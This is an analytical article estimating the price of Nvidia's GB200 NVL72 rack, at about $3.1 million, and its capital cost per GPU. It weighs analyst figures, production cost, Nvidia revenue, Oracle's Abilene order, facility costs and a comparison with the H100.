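# The price of an Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack and its capital cost per GPU

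## What the rack contains and what its price can mean

The Nvidia GB200 NVL72 is a computer the size of a tall cabinet, for training and running AI models. It links 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) so tightly that software can use them as one machine. Nvidia publishes no list price, but analysts usually estimate that a rack costs about $3 million.

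Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the number by dividing revenue by an estimated price per chip, as described in the *Methodology* for its chip-sales dataset. A price that is 20% too high gives a chip count about 17% too low. The price is also used to estimate what a data center costs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of AI data centers estimates that IT hardware makes up about two thirds of a site's capital cost, so overestimating the hardware cost by 20% makes the total about 13% too high.

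The GB200 is no longer Nvidia's newest machine. In August 2026 Nvidia reported that racks of a later generation, Vera Rubin, were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other partners. The GB200 rack is still a useful reference because its price is "fairly well documented", according to Epoch AI, at least for a market without price lists.

### The machine

Most of the rack is a stack of flat trays. Nvidia's *Hardware*, the documentation for the company's own-brand version, lists 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs (general-purpose processors that work alongside the GPUs). That makes 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a count of 5,184 copper cables behind the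 trays. They let any GPU reach any other through a single switch, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Links of this kind are generally eight to ten times faster than the network between racks.

The remaining space holds coolant pipes, two small management switches, power shelves that convert the building's alternating current to direct current, and a metal bar that distributes that current. Each compute tray also has solid-state drives and four network cards, one per GPU, for traffic leaving the rack. The rack includes these cards but not the large switches they connect to, which affects what its price covers.

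Cooling is the most unusual part of the design. According to Patel and colleagues, a rack of ordinary servers draws up to 12 kW, and a rack of air-cooled H100s, the previous generation of GPUs, draws about 40 kW. The GB200 NVL72 draws about 120 kW and produces too much heat for air to carry away, so liquid runs through metal plates on the GPUs and CPUs. Fans cool the network cards and drives.

Published figures for the rack's power draw range from about 120 to 135 kW. Nvidia gives about 120 kW, and Patel and colleagues calculate 123.6 kW including power conversion losses. Among server makers, HPE lists its version at 132 kW, with 115 kW cooled by liquid and 17 kW by air, and Supermicro gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kW. The figures probably differ partly because some are ratings and others are typical loads. Nvidia's design has eight 33 kW power shelves with half in reserve, so the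 other four can supply 132 kW, which matches HPE's figure.

Dividing the rack's 120 to 132 kW by its 72 GPUs gives 1.67 to 1.83 kW per GPU. The GPU has a rated maximum of 1.2 kW, and the rest goes to CPUs, switches, network cards, fans and conversion losses. SemiAnalysis' reference page *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* has a higher figure, 1.87 kW, because it adds a share of the cooling.

### Counting the chips

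One rack holds 72 GPUs, or 36 superchips, or 144 dies. All three numbers describe the same silicon.

A die is a single piece of silicon, and each Blackwell GPU is a package of two dies that work as one chip. Nvidia defines a GB200 superchip on its product page as a module of two such GPUs and one Grace CPU. The rack has 72 GPUs, so dividing its price by the 36 superchips gives twice the cost per GPU, and dividing by the 144 dies gives half.

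It is easy to confuse superchips with GPUs because the industry uses "GB200" for both. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta installation of "83K GB200 GPUs", meaning 83,000 individual GPUs. The site's 150 MW power supply confirms this, since it provides about 1.8 kW for each of 83,000 GPUs, which is close to the rack's draw per GPU. If the figure counted superchips, which have two GPUs each, the site would have 166,000 GPUs with 0.9 kW apiece, less than the rated maximum for the GPU alone, without CPUs or fans. Dividing power capacity by chip count works as a check on most announcements that give both. Epoch AI has found that a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, but it still cross-checks each case.

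Nvidia itself added the confusion over dies when it announced in March 2025 that it would count dies instead of packages as GPUs from the Rubin generation onward. Patel, Xie and Nishball pointed out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) that the coming "NVL144" rack would hold 72 GPU packages, the same number as the GB200 NVL72. The new count also spread to Blackwell. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reported that the four largest cloud companies had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages so far that year, containing 3.6 million dies, against 1.3 million GPUs of the older Hopper generation in 2024. The number of GPU packages bought had risen by about 38%, but comparing Blackwell dies with Hopper GPUs makes purchases appear to have nearly tripled. Later in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped, which Epoch AI reads as three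 million packages.

Nvidia dropped the practice in January 2026. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), the company went back to the name NVL72 for the Rubin rack to match how it had described Blackwell. Totals from the ten months when the practice was in use need the most care.

A rack does not always hold 72 GPUs. Meta's version of the NVL72 spreads them over two racks of 36, according to Ardestani and colleagues, so multiplying the number of Meta's racks by 72 would give twice the actual number of GPUs.

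### Four levels of price

"The price of a GB200" can refer to any of four purchases, each of which includes the one before it.

The smallest level is the GPU alone, for which Nvidia receives all the money. A GPU-only price is partly hypothetical for this machine, because nobody building the rack buys the GPUs by themselves. *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) explains that Nvidia supplies the GB200's compute board with the GPUs, the CPU, its memory and the voltage regulators already on it. Nvidia does sell a standalone Blackwell GPU, the B200, for other kinds of server. Its price helps in using revenue to estimate the number of chips sold, but it leaves out much of what the chip needs to run.

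The rack price, about $3 million, is what a buyer pays for the complete GB200 NVL72. Nvidia receives the largest share because it supplies the compute boards, switch trays and copper backplane. Server makers such as Supermicro and HPE earn the rest for the enclosure, power and cooling parts, assembly and testing. Nvidia's revenue from a rack is therefore usually lower than the price the final owner pays.

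Nvidia then splits that revenue again in its accounts. Its *Segment Information* lists $162.4 billion of data-center revenue under "Compute" and $31.4 billion under "Networking" for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Epoch AI notes that some of the rack price falls under Networking because the rack contains so much NVLink equipment. Dividing Compute revenue by GPUs shipped will therefore give a lower figure per GPU than dividing the rack price by 72, though both figures can be correct.

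All-in IT cost adds the rack's share of everything else in the computer room that computes, stores or moves data. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists this equipment for a standard cluster, which Nvidia builds in units of eight racks. Switches using InfiniBand, a fast network technology that Nvidia sells, carry GPU traffic between racks. Separate Ethernet switches carry storage and management traffic, and outside partners supply the storage systems.

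Nvidia may collect much of this money too, though it has competition. Patel and colleagues describe buyers choosing between Nvidia's InfiniBand, Nvidia's Ethernet and cheaper Ethernet switches that use Broadcom chips. Makers of optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that send data over fiber, also get a share. The rack price already includes the NVLink switches, so an allowance for networking should cover only the network outside the rack to avoid counting them twice.

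The widest measure is all-in IT cost plus facility cost, which covers the land, the building, the electrical systems and the cooling plant. The facility money goes to developers such as Crusoe, construction firms, equipment suppliers and land sellers. Epoch AI makes the same division, counting servers and network infrastructure as "compute" and the facility, land and utility works as "construction".

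The price of a rack may or may not include its cooling equipment. Supermicro offers a coolant distribution unit (the pump and heat exchanger that serve the liquid loop) inside the rack, a larger unit that stands in the row and serves several racks, or a liquid-to-air system for buildings with no cooling water. The in-rack unit is likely to be included in a quote for the rack, while the in-row unit may be in the building's budget. Meta's data center had no cooling water for the racks, so Ardestani and colleagues paired each of the two compute racks in a 72-GPU set with two cooling racks, using six cabinets in total to do the work of one GB200 NVL72.

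### Why buyers pay different prices

Nvidia used to publish prices for machines like this. Epoch AI suggests that the last flagship AI product with a published price may have been the 2020 DGX A100 server, at $199,000, and large customers could expect a discount even then. Buyers of the GB200 NVL72 negotiate the price. HPE sells its version by quote and warns that prices vary between resellers.

Prices differ partly because of the size of the buyer. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, buy enough racks to have bargaining power. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs, generally pay more per rack, and Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis keeps separate estimates for the two groups. AI developers, ordinary businesses and public bodies also buy racks, but often in much smaller numbers, so the price of one of these smaller orders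 is a poor guide to what Microsoft pays.

Many of these buyers never deal with Nvidia directly. According to the *Business* section of its annual filing, Nvidia delivers its data-center products as whole racks, subsystems or modules, and its direct customers include manufacturers, system integrators and distributors. Nvidia lists cloud companies as both direct and indirect customers. One direct customer accounted for 22% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%, but either could be a manufacturer building racks for somebody else. In that case, the manufacturer pays Nvidia one price and the owner pays the manufacturer another, under separate contracts.

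The hardware also varies, and in July 2024 Patel and colleagues described dozens of deployment variants. The main alternative at the time was the NVL36x2, which divides the 72 GPUs between two racks of about 66 kW each, for buildings that cannot power and cool a single 120 kW rack. It needs 36 NVLink switch chips instead of 18, plus extra cables between the racks, and draws about 10 kW more in total. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon had to use 36-GPU racks because its own network cards needed air cooling, so it paid more per GPU.

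Meta's two-rack version has 72 Grace CPUs for its 72 GPUs, twice the usual ratio. According to Ardestani and colleagues, the extra CPUs allowed twice the network bandwidth per GPU, which Meta wanted because the cluster would become part of a 1 GW build-out. SemiAnalysis had expected Meta to reserve this layout mostly for its recommendation systems. Because of the extra CPUs, Meta's cost for the two racks is not comparable with the price of the standard rack.

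The rack also varies in smaller ways between manufacturers. Supermicro fits eight power shelves, while Gigabyte fits six and leaves the buyer to choose a compatible cooling unit. Supermicro and HPE both offer installation and support with the hardware, so one quotation may include services that another omits.

The division of work between Nvidia and the manufacturers has also changed. For the GB300, the GB200's successor, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia would stop supplying the complete compute board and would sell the GPU module and the CPU separately, with customers buying most of the remaining parts themselves. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) described a possible move in the opposite direction for Vera Rubin, in which Nvidia would deliver finished compute trays that might represent around 90% of a server's cost. Nvidia's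 revenue per rack could therefore rise or fall between generations even if buyers paid the same price.

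## Estimating the price of the rack

Published estimates of the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack range from $2.6 million to about $3.5 million. They differ in date, type of buyer and how much equipment they cover, and some repeat others. Nvidia's production costs, its revenue and one very large order provide rough checks on them.

### Analysts' estimates

The familiar figure of $3 million goes back at least to May 2024, before Nvidia shipped the racks in volume. Investing.com's *HSBC ups Nvidia stock price target amid NVL server pricing strength* (2024) reported that HSBC analysts expected average prices of $3 million for the NVL72 and $1.8 million for the NVL36, a rack with half as many GPUs. They also expected a GB200 superchip to sell for $60,000 to $70,000. The rack prices were guesses about the future, which HSBC combined with assumed sales of 35,000 racks to forecast Nvidia's revenue.

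HSBC's estimates are consistent with each other. The rack's 36 superchips would cost $2.16 million to $2.52 million, which leaves $480,000 to $840,000 for switches, cables, power, cooling and assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell AI Superchips could cost up to $70,000* (2024) repeated the estimates but gave the rack 72 superchips, twice the real number. At HSBC's prices, 72 superchips would cost at least $4.3 million, well above its estimate for the whole rack.

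Epoch AI cites another HSBC estimate, of $2.6 million for the GB200 rack and $3 million for the GB300. *NVIDIA Might Have Lost AI GPU Pricing Power* (Zafar, 2025) reported that HSBC had downgraded Nvidia's shares after its analyst Frank Lee saw no significant price increase between the two racks. That seems inconsistent with a 15% rise from $2.6 million to $3 million, so the two figures may come from different dates or methods, as Epoch AI warns. Because so little is known about how HSBC arrived at $2.6 million, the figure works better as a low case than as a central estimate.

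SemiAnalysis gives the most clearly defined estimate because it separates the price of the rack from the all-in IT cost of $3.9 million. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) put the rack price at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler in August 2025, when buyers were already running the racks.

Epoch AI attributes a slightly different range to SemiAnalysis, from $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on whether the buyer is a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Patel and Nishball's text gives a dollar price only for hyperscalers, but they also compare costs for two sizes of neocloud. Epoch AI may have taken its range from that comparison or from one of SemiAnalysis' paid products. Higher prices for neoclouds would explain the top of the range but not why it starts at $3.2 million. That difference of 3% could easily come from a revision or a slightly different configuration.

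Readers who don't pay SemiAnalysis can see its $3.1 million rack price but not the assumptions about discounts and suppliers' margins behind it. The free part of its August 2025 article includes the rack price and a cost comparison with the H100, while subscribers also get the GB200's training benchmarks and an analysis of its reliability. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed costs separately. One product covers more than 50 components of the rack, with their suppliers and costs. Another, the AI Cloud TCO Model, calculates the cost of owning a GPU from server prices, power, data-center rent and the cost of capital. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* page publishes hourly rates from that model, but not the rack price used to calculate them.

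The brokerage Bernstein published a higher figure in late 2025, though it probably covers more equipment. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein estimated $3.4 million of compute hardware per rack, plus $2.5 million of physical infrastructure. Of the $5.9 million total, it attributed 39% to GPUs, 13% to networking, 3% to CPUs and 1 to 1.5% to storage. Those shares add up to about $3.3 million, nearly all of the compute hardware, so the $3.4 million seems to include storage and the network between racks. If so, it is an all-in IT cost and should be compared with SemiAnalysis's $3.9 million figure. Switches make up about 3% of Bernstein's total. Subtracting them and the storage from the $3.4 million leaves about $3.1 million for the rack, or somewhat more if some of the switches are the NVLink switches inside it.

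Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the GB200 rack at $2.8 million to $3.4 million, citing a single unnamed source. The same source put the GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million, which looks much too high. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) describes purchase orders for GB300 racks at just under $5 million each, even though these were small orders, which usually get the worst prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* gives a Morgan Stanley estimate of only about $4 million. The GB200 range is plausible mainly because other estimates fall inside it.

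There is also less evidence than the number of sources suggests. Data Gravity, for example, supports its GB200 price with the Tom's Hardware range and a $3 million figure from a writer at Barron's. In 2024, Tom's Hardware credited a Barron's writer with passing on HSBC's estimates, so the $3 million figure is probably HSBC's forecast again.

### Working up from production cost

Another approach is to estimate what Nvidia pays to make a GPU and add its profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the production cost of the standalone B200. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, costs about $2,900. Joining the memory and the two processor dies into one package costs another $1,100. The dies account for less than 15% of the total, and most of the rest goes to power components, assembly and packages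 that fail testing.

Few of these costs are public, so Epoch AI gave each one a plausible range and ran the calculation many times with different combinations of values. It assumed, for instance, that memory cost $14 to $17 per gigabyte and that 65% to 95% of finished packages passed testing. The result was a range of about $5,700 to $7,300 per GPU. An analyst at Raymond James had separately estimated about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

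Turning that cost into a price requires Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. The price equals the cost divided by one minus the margin:

- At a 75% margin, $6,400 ÷ 0.25 = $25,600.
- At an 80% margin, $6,400 ÷ 0.20 = $32,000.

Seventy-two GPUs would then cost $1.8 million to $2.3 million. In a $3.1 million rack, that leaves $0.8 million to $1.3 million for everything else, including the CPUs, switches, enclosure and the server maker's profit. Bernstein's 39% share for GPUs also comes to about $2.3 million.

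This calculation makes a rack price of around $3 million plausible, but it is too sensitive to the assumed margin to distinguish $2.6 million from $3.5 million. Raising the margin from 75% to 80% increases the estimated price by 25%. The 75% figure is an average for the whole company. Epoch AI's 80% figure for the B200 must depend on an assumed selling price, so using it to estimate the price is partly circular. Nvidia also earns most of its Blackwell revenue from boards and trays, on which Epoch AI expects lower margins than on the chip alone.

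Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, which comes to $2.2 million to $2.9 million for 72 GPUs. He later clarified that pricing would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip.

### Working back from revenue

Nvidia's revenue is a better check because Huang has also disclosed how many GPUs the company shipped. Epoch AI counts Blackwell GPUs from their estimated share of Compute revenue in each quarter, assuming a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the GB200.

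Epoch AI starts from rack price estimates equivalent to $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. After subtracting the part of the price that does not count as Compute revenue, it settles on $35,000 to $40,000. It then widens this range to allow for uncertainty, using an approach it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

With these prices, and higher ones for the GB300, the model estimates a total of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, compared with Huang's figure of 3 million packages. Both totals exclude China. The model's estimate is therefore about 15% too low. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, because Huang's original number was six million dies and the model's estimate is equivalent to only about five million.

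The gap is also larger than the model's uncertainty. Epoch AI publishes a high estimate for each quarter, which it considers 5% likely to be too low. The high estimates add up to 2.97 million, still slightly below Huang's total. An error in the same direction every quarter, such as a price that is too high, would produce this pattern.

Epoch AI's dataset uses prices of $37,000 for GPUs of the GB200 generation and $43,000 for those of the GB300 generation, which gives total sales of about $99.5 billion and an average of $39,200 per GPU. Dividing the same sales by 3 million GPUs gives an average of $33,200. If the prices are the only error, reducing both in proportion to match that average would lower the GB200 price to about $31,300 per GPU.

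That is Nvidia's Compute revenue per GPU, so the buyer's price has to be higher. For 72 GPUs, it comes to $2.25 million. Epoch AI suggests 18% as a rough upper limit on the share of a rack's price that Nvidia records as Networking. Data Gravity's breakdown of the similar GB300 rack shows slightly less than 8% going to parts from other suppliers. Adding back both shares gives a rack price of at most about $3.0 million. The same steps starting from $37,000 per GPU give $3.5 million. Taken at face value, Huang's disclosure points to a price in the lower half of the published estimates.

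Some of the gap probably has other causes, however:

- **Too much revenue assigned to Hopper.** The model counts 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, while Huang gave 4 million. Moving the revenue from 300,000 Hoppers to Blackwell, at $25,000 each, would add about 190,000 Blackwells and close roughly 40% of the gap. Huang may have rounded his Hopper figure, though, in which case there is less to move.
- **Too many GB300s.** The model may overestimate the share of the more expensive generation. This can explain only part of the gap, because pricing every Blackwell at $37,000 still gives just 2.69 million.
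- **Cheaper versions.** Epoch AI applies rack-based prices to all Blackwells, including those Nvidia sold for ordinary servers. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, write that most Blackwell GPUs go into racks of the NVL72 type. Even if half had sold outside them at $30,000, the average would fall only to $34,600.

None of these corrections could close the gap alone, but a combination could, without any change in the GB200's price. The comparison is a modest reason to doubt the highest rack estimates, but it is not strong enough to justify replacing $3.1 million with a lower figure.

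Nvidia has also said that hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week by April 2025, or about 13,000 a quarter. Its data-center revenue in the following quarter was $41 billion, so if sales kept pace with installations, it earned at most about $3.2 million per rack. The true figure would have been lower, since the $41 billion also included Hopper GPUs and sales to other customers. This limit is loose, but it makes an average price much above $3.5 million hard to believe.

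### Oracle's order for Abilene

A large purchase with a known price and quantity should be better evidence than the preceding figures. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on Nvidia chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI would use. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) puts the purchase at about 400,000 GB200s and the site's eventual power consumption at 1.2 GW.

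Unfortunately, the 400,000 could be GPUs or superchips. SiliconANGLE describes each chip as having two GPUs, but journalists often add such descriptions themselves. The choice changes the price per rack by a factor of two:

| Meaning of "400,000 GB200s" | Racks | Price per rack | Power at 123.6 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 GPUs | 5,556 | $7.2 million | 0.69 GW |
| 400,000 superchips | 11,111 | $3.6 million | 1.37 GW |

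If the order was for GPUs, the racks would fit comfortably within the site's power supply, but the price per rack would be more than twice what any analyst suggests. Networking and storage cannot account for the difference, because even at SemiAnalysis' all-in cost, 5,556 racks would come to about $22 billion, leaving $18 billion unexplained.

If the order was for superchips, the price looks reasonable, but the racks would need more power than the whole site has, even before cooling. Techzine's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia GB200 superchips for OpenAI* assumes the order was for superchips and puts the total demand at about 1.5 GW. It argues that the site could cope because the racks would not all run at full power at once. But they would have to average less than 87% of their maximum power, and even less to leave enough for cooling.

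Assuming that Oracle bought as many racks as the site could power does not reconcile the figures either. The site could run about 9,700 racks at full load if it used no electricity for anything else, and dividing $40 billion by that number gives $4.1 million per rack. Oracle may have planned to install some of the hardware elsewhere, or the $40 billion may cover other equipment or later generations of chips. The reported figures could also be rough.

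The rack price implied by the order therefore depends on what the order contained. Assuming it was for superchips because that gives a plausible price of $3.6 million would be circular. Even if the order was for superchips, the $3.6 million might include networking and storage. If these took the same share as in SemiAnalysis' estimate, the rack alone would cost about $2.9 million. Techzine's own price of around $3.5 million per rack may not be separate evidence, because it is close to $40 billion divided by its count of 11,000 racks.

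### Choosing a price

A reasonable price range for the GB200 NVL72 is $2.8 million to $3.5 million, with a central estimate of $3.1 million. SemiAnalysis' estimate deserves the most weight because it dates from when buyers were using the racks, applies to a specific type of buyer and excludes equipment outside the rack. HSBC's estimate of $2.6 million is below the range, but it is worth testing in any calculation where a lower price would change the conclusion.

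Where the price falls within that range depends mostly on the buyer. A reasonable estimate is $3.1 million for a hyperscaler and $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a neocloud, though the largest neoclouds probably pay close to $3.2 million. A market-wide average should be close to the hyperscaler price because hyperscalers buy so many of the racks.

Small buyers may pay more than $3.5 million. The GB300 orders that Data Gravity reviewed cost about 25% more than Morgan Stanley's estimate, and the same premium would raise the price of a $3.1 million GB200 rack to $3.9 million. Part of that difference could reflect when the orders were placed, so 25% is only a guide to the premium small buyers might pay.

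The date is harder to adjust for. HSBC's $3 million was a 2024 forecast, and SemiAnalysis used a different method to reach $3.1 million in 2025, so the difference does not show that prices rose. Hardware often gets cheaper as it ages. SemiAnalysis estimates that the price of an eight-GPU H100 server fell from about $270,000 in 2023 to $190,000 in 2025. But Tom's Hardware has since reported rapid increases in component prices, especially for memory, which could cancel out a similar fall for the GB200. For an order after 2025, it makes sense to keep $3.1 million as the central figure and test the full range.

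A quotation for a specific rack is better than any of these estimates if it covers the same things. Tom's Hardware's source warned that some quoted prices are what a manufacturer charges without a proper warranty. An in-rack cooling unit makes much less difference, adding only about $32,000 to the GB300 orders. The two-rack version changes the price more, since HSBC's price of $1.8 million for an NVL36 implies $3.6 million for a pair with 72 GPUs, 20% more than its estimate for the single rack.

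## From the rack price to a capital cost per GPU

A GB200 NVL72 costs about $43,000 per GPU for the rack alone, and $75,000 or more per GPU including the rest of the cluster and the building. Each figure is a total divided by 72, so most mistakes come from losing track of what the total includes.

### Adding the network, storage and building

At the central estimate of $3.1 million, the rack costs $43,056 per GPU. The range of $2.8 million to $3.5 million gives $39,000 to $49,000 per GPU.

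SemiAnalysis's all-in IT cost of $3.9 million per rack comes to about $54,000 per GPU. The $800,000 above the rack price covers networking, storage and unspecified other items. It adds 26% to the rack price, or about $11,000 per GPU. Patel and Nishball give no breakdown, so a buyer with an unusually cheap network or a lot of storage cannot easily adjust the figure.

These costs exclude the data center itself, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates at $1.5 million per rack. The three Bank of Italy economists averaged figures from property firms and trade publications, after adjusting the figures for ordinary data centers to suit dense, liquid-cooled racks. Their estimate includes $530,000 per rack for electrical systems, $380,000 for cooling, $240,000 for the building, $120,000 for land and $240,000 for other items. It excludes a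 power station because they assume that the owner buys electricity from someone else.

With a rack price of $3.0 million, the table's total is $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU. This is less than the full cost of a working GPU because the table has no line for cluster networking or storage. According to a footnote, cloud companies' income from networking and storage services may depend on separate hardware that the table leaves out. The "other" line is too small to cover this hardware, since SemiAnalysis allows more than three times as much for it.

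SemiAnalysis's $3.9 million excludes the facility. Adding $1.5 million for it gives $5.4 million per rack, or $75,000 per GPU. Combining the two sources risks double counting because neither defines its smaller categories. Some of the "other" $240,000 could be equipment that SemiAnalysis has already counted, and a cooling unit could appear in both the rack price and the building's budget. If the whole "other" line were a duplicate, the total would fall by about $3,300 per GPU.

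The facility cost is a bigger source of uncertainty. Bernstein's late-2025 estimate was $2.5 million per rack, $1 million more than the Bank of Italy economists' figure. That gap is wider than the $2.8 million to $3.5 million range for the rack price. Bernstein's total of $5.9 million per rack, or $82,000 per GPU, comes from a single model, so its rack and facility costs should be consistent with each other.

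| Scope | Per rack | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Rack only (SemiAnalysis) | $3.1 million | $43,000 |
| Rack, cluster network and storage (SemiAnalysis) | $3.9 million | $54,000 |
| Rack and facility, without cluster network or storage (Carpinelli and colleagues) | $4.5 million | $62,500 |
| All-in IT cost and facility (two sources combined) | $5.4 million | $75,000 |
| All-in IT cost and facility (Bernstein) | $5.9 million | $82,000 |

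Nvidia's own figure fits none of these rows. In a June 2026 page on the economics of AI data centers, NVIDIA (2026) describes a GB200 NVL72 turning a $5 million investment into $75 million of revenue. The $5 million works out to $69,000 per GPU. Nvidia calls it a hardware investment but does not list what it buys. It is too high for the rack alone at most buyers' prices, and could be a generous all-in IT cost or the cost of a rack with part of its facility. Nvidia uses the figure to promote the returns on its hardware, and without a stated scope it is not much use as a price.

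### Comparison with the H100

The H100 is a natural comparison because it was the standard GPU for training large models before Blackwell. Patel and Nishball put a typical hyperscaler's all-in cost for the $190,000 eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000, or about $31,000 per GPU. On their figures, a GB200 costs about 1.7 times as much as an H100. They find a ratio of 1.6 to 1.7 across hyperscalers and two sizes of neocloud.

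Without their networks, the H100 server costs $23,750 per GPU and the GB200 rack costs 1.8 times as much per GPU. The ratio falls when the other equipment is included because it adds 32% to the price of the H100 server but only 26% to that of the rack.

Total cost of ownership includes capital and running costs such as electricity. The GB200 chip draws up to 1,200 W, compared with 700 W for the H100, but Patel and Nishball find that running costs per GPU are not much higher overall. They put the GB200's total cost of ownership at about 1.6 times the H100's.

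A GB200 therefore has to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to match its cost per unit of training. If it is 2.4 times as fast, each unit costs 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or about two thirds, of what it costs on an H100.

On paper, the GB200 passes easily. Nvidia rates it at about 5 PFLOPS (quadrillion calculations per second) per GPU in FP8, an eight-bit number format common in training. That is about 2.5 times the H100's rating of about 2 PFLOPS.

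Peak speed is a poor guide to training speed, though, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, H100s training Meta's Llama 3 405B model reached about 43% of their peak FP8 speed. A GB200 would need to reach about 28% of its own, higher peak to break even. New chips often reach a smaller share of their peak at first because their software is less mature. On another benchmark, software updates during 2024 alone made the H100 34% faster in FP8, more than a year after it went on sale.

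When Meta was planning its 83,000-GPU cluster, Ardestani and colleagues projected that a GB200 running at its full 1,200 W would deliver 2.5 times the training performance of an H100, and 2.4 times if limited to 960 W. Both figures are well above the break-even speed of 1.6, but they come from simulations made before Meta had the hardware running at scale. They also apply to Meta's two-rack version, which has a faster network and probably costs more. Even if that version cost 20% more to own, the break-even speed would rise only to about 1.9.

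The 960 W limit barely changes the capital cost of computing. It slows each GPU by about 4%, but by Meta's calculation it lets the same 150 MW site hold 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000, which cuts the facility cost per GPU by about 14%. With $54,000 of IT equipment and $21,000 of facility per GPU, the two effects almost cancel. Meta does gain about 11% more computing from the same electricity supply. It later raised the limit to 1,020 W, after measurements showed that the racks had spare power.

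Peak speed per dollar is a less favorable measure of the GB200's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 provides about 1.75 times as much as the H100, based on the price of the GPU or module without the server and network. At SemiAnalysis's all-in costs, the ratio is about 1.4. Part of the difference comes from the H100's price, since Epoch AI uses $26,000 for the GPU alone, which is more than SemiAnalysis gives for one GPU's share of an entire server.

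### Reliability

In August 2025 Patel and Nishball warned that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. They said the copper backplane that connects the GPUs still failed too often, even after extensive testing, and that operators found the tools for diagnosing its faults inadequate. They expected considerable improvement by the end of the year but asked whether downtime would cancel out the GB200's cost advantage.

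Meta has since trained its Muse Wonder frontier models on a cluster in Ohio that combines GB200 racks with a second Nvidia platform (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Prometheus*). "Goodput", the share of the cluster's potential that goes into useful work, exceeded 85% in the initial training and 90% in the later reinforcement learning.

Interruptions still came on average once every 47,000 GPU-hours, or about every five hours for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised that interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. Meta does not give separate figures for the GB200, so GB200 racks could be more or less reliable than the average.

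Failed and spare GPUs also add to the cost. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), more than 11% of the GPUs in Meta's Ohio cluster have failed or are idle spares. If 11% of a cluster's GPUs do no work, the all-in IT cost per working GPU rises from $54,000 to about $61,000.

These losses do not seem large enough to reverse the result. Suppose a GB200 is 2.4 times as fast as an H100, but 11% of the GPUs are out of use and the rest lose 15% of their potential. The average speed falls to 2.4 × 0.89 × 0.85, or about 1.8 times that of an H100 that never fails. That is still above 1.6, and it understates the GB200's advantage, because H100 clusters also break down and need spares. SemiAnalysis's warning was reasonable when there had been no large runs, but it is no longer a good reason to expect the GB200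 to fail the test.

### Prices of later racks

The GB200's $3.1 million price is not a reliable guide to the price of its successors, even though they look similar and also hold 72 GPUs. Estimates for the GB300 alone run from $3 million to $6.5 million. Epoch AI cites a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $56,000 per GPU. In the small purchase orders that Data Gravity, which belongs to an investment firm, reviewed in August 2026, the price was just under $5 million per rack, or about $69,000 per GPU.

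Each GB300 GPU has about 100 GB more high-bandwidth memory than a GB200 GPU, and Epoch AI estimates that this alone would add about $6,000 to its price. For 72 GPUs that is roughly $430,000, enough to raise the price of a rack from $3.1 million to $3.5 million. The estimate assumes memory at $15 per gigabyte, and later price rises could account for some of the remaining price difference between the two racks. Order size probably affects the price too, so $4 million is a more sensible figure for a large buyer than $5 million.

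Data Gravity also gives a "deployed" cost of $5.7 million for a GB300 rack, or $79,000 per GPU. This includes getting the rack running in a suitable existing building, but excludes construction, storage and the cluster's core switches. The figure is close to the $75,000 combined figure for the GB200, but the two cover different things.

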